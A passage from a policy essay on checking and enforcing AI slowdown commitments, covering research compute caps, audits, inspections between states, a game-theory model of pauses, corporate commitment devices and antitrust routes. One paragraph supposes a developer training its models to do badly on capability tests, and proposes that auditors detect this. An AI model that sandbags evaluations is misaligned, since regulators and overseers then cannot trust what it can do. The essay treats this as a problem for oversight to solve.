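An audit of one company does not automatically cover compute that belongs to others, and a developer might benefit from research that a partner or supplier did on its own machines. Dean and Larsen would have the developer state in each report that it was not doing this, so that to evade the cap this way it would have to lie rather than just leave it out. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposed that developers also agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Auditors could check these promises against contracts and payments, but would still need some cooperation from the other companies.

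Researchers could also misclassify work, perhaps unintentionally. A better way to monitor AI agents may also make the agents more useful, and people who want to continue a project will tend to emphasise its safety benefits. Dean and Larsen's broad definition helps by counting mixed work as capabilities research. But developers would still be tempted to expand any category outside the cap, as navies expanded their cruiser fleets after 1922.

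Random sampling could expose large-scale mislabelling. If 10 per cent of the compute in the exempt research category went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 projects would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If the share were 2 per cent, the chance would be 45 per cent in one report, but about 97 per cent over six reports with fresh samples. These figures assume that an auditor would recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which is the difficult part.

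*How to pace the US frontier* suggests avoiding the judgement by making companies publish their safety research. Under one version, a developer would use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research whose code and results it made public, with limited exceptions. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capabilities. A company could still use the safety compute to improve its models, but its competitors would get the improvements free. However, the company might keep its best methods out of the safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to its products. The AI Futures Project therefore proposed starting with a safety share of about 5 per cent and increasing it if the arrangement worked.

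Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit, even when everyone obeys it. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given result, a developer at the 15 per cent cap can achieve what would previously have taken 30 per cent. *Beyond the Threshold* makes the same criticism of the EU's 10^25 figure. Regulators could test the models regularly and tighten the cap if capabilities were rising too quickly. A company might then train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the relevant tasks and reviewing the company's research for signs of it.

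### Checks between states

Governments have more ways to cheat than companies do, and more reason to refuse inspections. Scher and Thiergart consider what two governments, such as those of the United States and China, could verify about each other if both sincerely wanted an agreement but neither trusted the other to keep it.

Deciding which data centres are too small to matter is difficult because several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might be able to train a large model together. An agreement that exempted small sites would encourage a cheating government to use them, so inspectors might have to monitor many more sites than those that do most of the training today.

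Another proposal is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that would destroy the chip if anyone opened it. The processor could record the contents of the chip's memory, so that inspectors could compare them with the declared job, or it could control which other chips that chip exchanged data with. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In late 2026, governments still could not rely on such tools. The estimate may still have been right about how long the work would take, because the two years start only when someone funds the work.

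Chips already in use are easier to account for if a few countries hold most of them. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls can help by reducing the number of governments that have to take part. But these controls can also make the excluded countries less willing to cooperate, as China's view of American chip controls suggests.

### Limits on research

A limit on large training runs would not stop people from discovering better methods in smaller experiments. Scher lists 28 ways governments might check compliance with restrictions on the research itself, but does not decide which research to ban.

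Small experiments are almost impossible to detect from their compute use. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. Researchers had developed around half of the improvements with less than the equivalent of eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations. The 60,000 chips in the earlier example could run 7,500 experiments of that size at once.

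Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers need them because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. Some important improvements are also worth much more at a large scale. A restriction might therefore stop researchers from confirming their best ideas, though they could still come up with them.

Scher's suggestions for known companies rely mostly on monitoring people and documents. An AI system could screen all of a company's code and report possible violations without showing the code to a human inspector. Researchers could register their plans in advance. Companies could periodically submit statements from five or more employees in different divisions, each confirming that no forbidden research was under way. A manager who wanted to hide a project would then have to keep it from those employees or persuade them all to lie.

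Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no member has done so. An AI agreement could include similar powers, but governments might be just as reluctant to use them.

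The growing use of AI agents in research makes some of these methods less useful. A developer can copy an agent thousands of times, and an agent will not quit and talk to the press. But constantly monitoring agents raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring employees. Inspectors could read everything an agent wrote if they knew where it was running.

### Evaluators inside the company

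Amodei wants the law to require frontier developers to give outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access". As Lifland quotes the proposal, these evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate and check that those practices "operate as described". Lifland supports the idea. Scher recommends a similar arrangement for research limits and cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

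Evaluators with this access could check whether developers kept many of the promises they made in 2026. They could see whether Anthropic had started pretraining, whether engineers had moved to safety work, and whether a team was using a new model before its waiting period ended. They would also hear what employees said to one another, which is difficult to fake for months. If a developer gave them its job logs and chip inventory, they could also check how it divided its compute.

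Anyone checking the promise would find it hard to confirm that the company had no chips elsewhere, because the people around them might not know either. They would also struggle to say how fast the company would have gone without the promise.

Giving evaluators the same access as an ordinary employee may also be too limited, since Anthropic can withhold even its unredacted Risk Reports from most of its staff. Evaluators would need a senior employee's access and the right to publish what they found. A developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can also usually end their access when it chooses, whereas the nuclear inspectors work for a public regulator.

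Amodei's proposal concerns safety practices and does not specifically call for an audit of how companies divide their compute. Lifland still described the disclosures in November as something for companies to set up, and no developer appears to have published an audited split by early December.

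## What would make rivals rely on a checked promise

An auditor can report that a developer is using 15 per cent of its chips for research, but not what the developer will do a few days later. Before giving up a project because of that report, a rival would want reason to expect the promise to last, or enough warning to respond if it did not.

### Why warning time shrinks during a pause

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement between two rival countries to pause work on more capable AI. One country is six months ahead, and either might secretly resume work.

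The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion is fast when the follower has a lot to learn and slows as the gap closes. If the leader stops, the follower therefore takes longer than six months to catch up, because it has to make the last part of the progress mostly by itself. In the simplest version of the model,

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u,

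where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If diffusion contributes four times as much as research, catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. In Gan's main example diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, and the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

Gan then assigns each country a value for every outcome, combining the risk of catastrophe, the benefit of controlling powerful AI and the cost of developing it.

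| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

A country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, because racing is better than waiting. If p is the chance of timely discovery, a cheater's expected payoff is 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p). Once p reaches about 32 per cent, this is no better than the 2.5 from pausing, so monitoring can deter cheating even if it usually fails to catch it.

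Monitoring must detect cheating before the cheater catches up. The faster a country could catch up, the more intensive the monitoring must be, and the more it costs both countries. In Gan's example, a joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5. The cost reaches that limit when the follower could catch up in 6.89 months.

The follower gets closer to that point during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips to do it with, so it catches up faster even though the capability gap has not changed.

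| Month of the pause | Months the follower would need to catch up | Monitoring cost to each country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation can work no later than month 18.9.

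Cooperation can last until month 25.5 if the follower also agrees to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify it. This makes the joint pause safer and therefore more valuable, so the countries gain less from cheating and are willing to pay more for monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. The agreement does not break down then, because Gan's pause is due to end after 36 months and a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

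### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides two of the most important ones, the values of survival and control. Small changes move the dates a lot. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a breach, and never starts if monitoring costs twice as much.

The follower in the main example is also much weaker than China appears to be. Its research matches what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts the ratio at roughly seven, so China has about 11 to 14 per cent as much. Gan also tested stronger followers that were still six months behind. Cooperation ended at month 8.0 when the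 follower's research matched what the leader could do with about 7 per cent of its compute, and at month 2.5 when the figure was about 18 per cent. By this rough comparison, an agreement between the United States and China would last well under a year on Gan's other assumptions. Cheaper monitoring would make it last longer, and China may get less research out of each chip than the comparison assumes.

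Gan may also overstate the reward for cheating by assuming that a follower that overtakes the paused leader gains a decisive advantage. In the same simulation, a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6. The early overtaking therefore matters only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead.

The leader's threat to restart may not be believable either. Gan also ran the example with the catastrophe risks from the underlying scenario, in which racing from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in disaster. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race, and the follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, so cooperation becomes possible in month 6.1, but it ends in month 10.4.

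Gan assumes that compute will keep growing, but governments could agree to limit it. If neither country added chips during the pause, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking. This is a strong reason to limit how many chips each side has as well as how it uses them. During the 2026 slowdown, developers paused some uses of their chips but kept adding more chips.

### Ways to bind a company

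A developer could reassure rivals by making its promise slow or expensive to break. But owners can nearly always release their own company from a promise. If the directors, the shareholders and everyone else with a right to object agree to drop a restriction, no one is left to enforce it in court.

A charter clause is the simplest restriction. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and in Delaware the directors and a majority of the voting shares can normally amend the charter, though the clause can require a larger majority. A listed company must announce such a vote, so rivals would get some warning. Industrial foundations like those in Denmark offer better protection, because a public authority has to approve the change.

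A controlling trust gives power to people who do not profit from expansion. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of its shareholders could change the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. Trustees may also be unable to use the powers they have. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. OpenAI also dropped its cap on returns while under non-profit control.

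A developer could deposit money that it would lose if an auditor reported a breach. If breaking the promise were worth $30 billion and auditors caught three breaches in four, the deposit would have to exceed $40 billion, about half of what Anthropic raised in its stock market listing. A developer that kept its promise would lose only the return it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. Quek found this kind of recoverable cost persuasive.

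However, American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the loss it is meant to cover, and a rival's loss from a secret training run would be hard to prove. A law could require the deposit instead, as American law already requires coal companies to post bonds guaranteeing that they will restore the land they mine. The holder of the deposit should not keep it after a breach, since the holder would then profit from the breach and might agree to overlook one for a share of the gains.

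A firm can also make a promise expensive to break by agreeing to pay its lenders more if it does. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds that would pay an extra 0.25 percentage points of interest if it missed a climate target. It missed its 2023 target and had to pay. The same penalty on $10 billion of debt would be only $25 million a year, so an AI developer would need a far steeper one.

Contracts with customers or chip suppliers are weaker, because the two sides can agree to cancel a clause at any time. A customer might have the right to a refund if the developer exceeded its limit, but most customers would prefer a better model. A chip supplier that had promised not to sell more than a certain number of chips would usually be glad to sell more. Such contracts are useful only if the other party would lose from a breach and would refuse payment to allow it.

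A developer could also sell its chips or stop ordering new ones. If it sold them to a rival or a cloud company, the world would have as much compute as before, and the developer could perhaps rent the same chips back. Stopping orders is more convincing when chips are scarce, because a developer that changed its mind would have to wait for new ones. But a competitor may take its place in the queue.

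A law binds the company's rivals too, and the owners cannot waive it. Congress usually takes months or years to repeal a law, but an administration can stop enforcing one almost at once. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Device | Who could undo it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Charter clause | Directors and shareholders | One to three months |
| Controlling trust | Trustees, or a large majority of shareholders if its terms allow | Days to months |
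| Forfeitable deposit | Whoever holds it, or a court | Days by agreement, years in court |
| Contract with a customer or supplier | The two parties | A day |
| Selling chips | The developer, by renting others | Days if chips are available |
| Not ordering chips | The developer | Months, or longer if it needs a new data centre |
| Law | Legislators, or officials who stop enforcing it | Months or years to repeal, days to stop enforcing |

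Almost every commitment device can be undone, so requiring a developer to give notice may be more realistic than binding it forever. The developer could promise to limit its research and keep its auditors until six months after it announced its withdrawal. It would forfeit its deposit if it expanded without notice. Rivals would then know roughly how much time they had, as the naval powers did when Japan withdrew from the Washington treaty.

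### Shutting a company down

The most drastic proposal is for one leading developer to close. *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that the company, whichever it is, should announce that it cannot make its technology safe and does not want to be responsible for human extinction. Governments would find it hard to dismiss the warning from a company giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The closure might also show other companies that someone was willing to stop first.

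The essay acknowledges that a shutdown would probably not slow the whole industry by itself. Replying to comments, its author called the chance of any company doing it minimal. In the milder version, a company would spend everything on safety research and coordination until its money ran out. One commenter suggested that a company could stop training better models and keep selling its existing ones.

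A shutdown would prove a company's sincerity better than anything else it could do, though some people would say it had quit because it was losing. But shutting down would do much less to restrain competitors. Commenters on *A frontier AI company should shut down* objected that customers would move to other companies, which could hire its staff and boast that they knew how to build AI safely. One commenter thought the government would demand its models, chips and research for national security reasons. Cloud companies would also rent its chips to someone else. After closing, the company could no longer offer to hold back in return for anything, whereas a company that has only paused can still threaten to resume.

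The essay argues that Anthropic could legally close because it is a public benefit corporation. But a Delaware company normally needs a shareholder vote to dissolve, and Anthropic now has public shareholders who bought in recently. The milder version would be easier because the directors could stop training new models without dissolving the company.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that people are often too pessimistic about whether rivals can restrain each other. If racing is dangerous enough, a country that expects its rival to hold back will want to hold back too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. The pessimists instead assume a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does.

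In Carlsmith's example, your country has a 50 per cent chance of causing extinction if it builds superintelligence first, and your rival has a 60 per cent chance if it is first. If both go slowly, the risk falls to 10 per cent. Suppose you value survival at 100 in a world your country leads, 40 in one your rival leads and 70 in a shared one, and you value extinction at 0.

- If your rival holds back, racing is worth 50% × 100 = 50 to you and holding back is worth 90% × 70 = 63.
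- If your rival races, holding back is worth 40% × 40 = 16. Racing as well gives you an even chance of finishing first, which is worth (50 + 16) ÷ 2 = 33.

You should therefore do whatever you expect your rival to do. But if you thought your own programme had only a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction, racing against a restrained rival would be worth 80, and you would race whatever your rival did. Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma for a similar reason, since a country that cheats alone in the model faces only a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, neither country would want to cheat if that risk were above 34 per cent. Persuading a rival that racing is dangerous can therefore partly replace monitoring. Carlsmith warns that persuasion may fail with leaders who do not take the danger seriously and would race regardless.

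If a developer promises unconditionally to keep research below 15 per cent of its compute for a year, its rivals know what to expect but have no reason to reciprocate. It can reward them for restraint by promising instead to cut research by as much as they do. But if two developers each promise only to match the other's cuts, both can keep racing without breaking their promises, because neither has to cut first. One of them still has to make a first cut, which could be small.

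With a threshold promise, a developer stops once enough others have agreed to stop. Suppose each of five developers would hold back only if at least three of the others did. If they sign a commitment that takes effect with the fourth signature, signing first is safe, because it binds no one until enough have joined. Similarly, the Paris climate agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries producing at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions had joined.

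"We stop if the others do" is a threshold promise that requires everyone to join, so a single refusal defeats it. Anthropic's offer in June came close to this because it depended on all the developers at or near the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI as seeking a similar condition for countries, a pause under a treaty that China would also have to sign. A lower threshold is easier to reach but leaves more competitors free to race. Setting the threshold by share of compute instead of number of companies would help, because a group holding 90 per cent of the relevant chips could tolerate a few small holdouts.

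A conditional promise must also specify what counts as stopping, who judges it, and how soon everyone may resume after a breach. Otherwise a developer could use any ambiguous report about a rival as an excuse to withdraw.

### How far a lead allows a country to slow down

Amodei thinks that until China joins an agreement, democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A slowdown uses up the lead more gradually than a full stop. A leader six months ahead of a rival whose pace does not change can run at half speed for a year, or three-quarters speed for two years, before the rival catches up.

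Slowing the leader may also slow its rivals, which would make its lead last longer. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. They separate what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, including through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to learn from them. *America First* suggests that coordination among American companies might also slow the progress of open models elsewhere, but calls this speculation. The same effect stretches a six-month lead to 12 months in Gan's main example.

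If China depends heavily on copying, racing gains the United States little, because China will also keep up with a leader that speeds up. But if China depends mostly on its own research, an American pause will not slow it much. Better security makes copying harder, and Parrack argues that a slower pace would give American companies time to improve their security. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months.

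Parrack also argues that America's real advantage is its compute, not its lead of a few months. A leading American developer has perhaps 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. If both devoted 66 per cent of their compute to research and the American company then cut its share to 15 per cent, it would have about 80 per cent as much research compute as its competitor and work about 89 per cent as fast. It would lose roughly one month of its lead every nine months. A cap on research could therefore last much longer than a complete stop, unless Chinese developers pooled their chips or the American advantage shrank.

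The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. Gan simulated several American-style domestic rules while the follower kept racing. A monthly limit on risk made the leader's programme safer but raised the overall chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. The leader slowed most near the end, when the follower could draw close with highly capable and less safe AI. Spreading the delay over the whole period, with 5 per cent of compute for capabilities research and 25 per cent for safety, cut the chance to 41 per cent. These results assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. Without that assumption, spreading the delay in this way leaves an 86 per cent chance of catastrophe.

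In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) disputes the idea of a single lead, because one country might have the better model while the other has more robots, factories or trained engineers. That makes it hard to say when a slowdown has used up the lead. A government could instead monitor the specific abilities it fears, such as a rival's ability to break through its cyber defences.

Export controls can lengthen the American lead, but they also antagonise Beijing. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the Chinese government's hostile response to Amodei's September essay, which proposed both a slowdown and tighter chip controls. AEI argues in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that China must match any American slowdown with restraint of its own, but China has little reason to agree to limits that would make its disadvantage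 permanent, which is what Japan's admirals resented about the 60 per cent ratio.

### Promises between states

A large American lead might also frighten China into acting before it was too late. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reduce that danger. The restraint they discuss is a commitment not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if the United States became strong enough to do so. They do not propose that it stop developing AI.

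Patell and Guest identify two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. First, power may shift. A penalty that looks enormous today might look trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could behave well until it was strong enough not to. Second, intentions may change, because voters elect new leaders and power can alter those already in office. Even a sincere promise from one president is weak evidence of what the next will do.

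Both problems also affect promises between companies. A $40 billion deposit might not restrain a developer that expected to automate most of the economy, and a new chief executive might not share the old one's views. A deposit that grew with the company's value would partly solve the first problem. Having the board renew the promise regularly would reveal a change of mind, though it would not prevent one.

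Patell and Guest doubt that fear for its reputation would be enough to make a government keep a public promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it, and other states can punish a breach later only if they still have the power to. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to attack its rivals in this way. Some of these depend on technology that does not exist yet.

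Under such a promise, the United States would give up some freedom to use its strength and might have to agree to penalties too large to be politically acceptable. Patell and Guest answer that this would still be worthwhile if it prevented a war, and that during the Cold War the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the peace rather than to maximise its chance of winning. They also think the promise need not be perfect. China might doubt that AI could ever give the United States such an advantage, or might expect to catch up later. In either case, a modest improvement in trust might be enough to prevent an attack.

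A private company's promise may not reassure a foreign government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built a champion Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. A government that thinks this way would want a guarantee from the US government as well as from the company.

### Lawful ways to hold back together

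Companies cannot sign a threshold promise among themselves without risking an antitrust case like *Buist v. Anthropic*.

It is safest for the government to set the limit, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and American courts generally protect their right to lobby for one together, even if it would reduce competition. In November Amodei proposed that legislation include audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely. A law could also contain its own threshold, for example by tightening a cap on research once China had adopted an equivalent cap that inspectors could check. Carlsmith is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international agreements, because a national government can already enforce its rules on every company in the country.

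An exemption from antitrust law would let companies negotiate the details themselves. The Defense Production Act already allows federal officials to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would work, and officials supervise the meetings. It is uncertain whether slowing AI would qualify, and the administration has dismissed the companies' request for a broader exemption. The Justice Department can also tell companies whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer does not stop customers from suing.

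Without a new law or an exemption, each company could make its own promise and have the same auditor check them all. The auditor would publish what each company had done, using one set of definitions. It would not pass on anyone's plans, because courts can find a conspiracy even when competitors communicate only through a third party. In 1939 the Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy among film distributors after a cinema chain sent them all the same letter, naming every recipient.

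Separate promises are the quickest of these routes, but they lack most of the advantages of a conditional promise because a company cannot safely offer its restraint in exchange for a competitor's. It can generally still read the competitor's published audit and decide independently to hold back for another three months.
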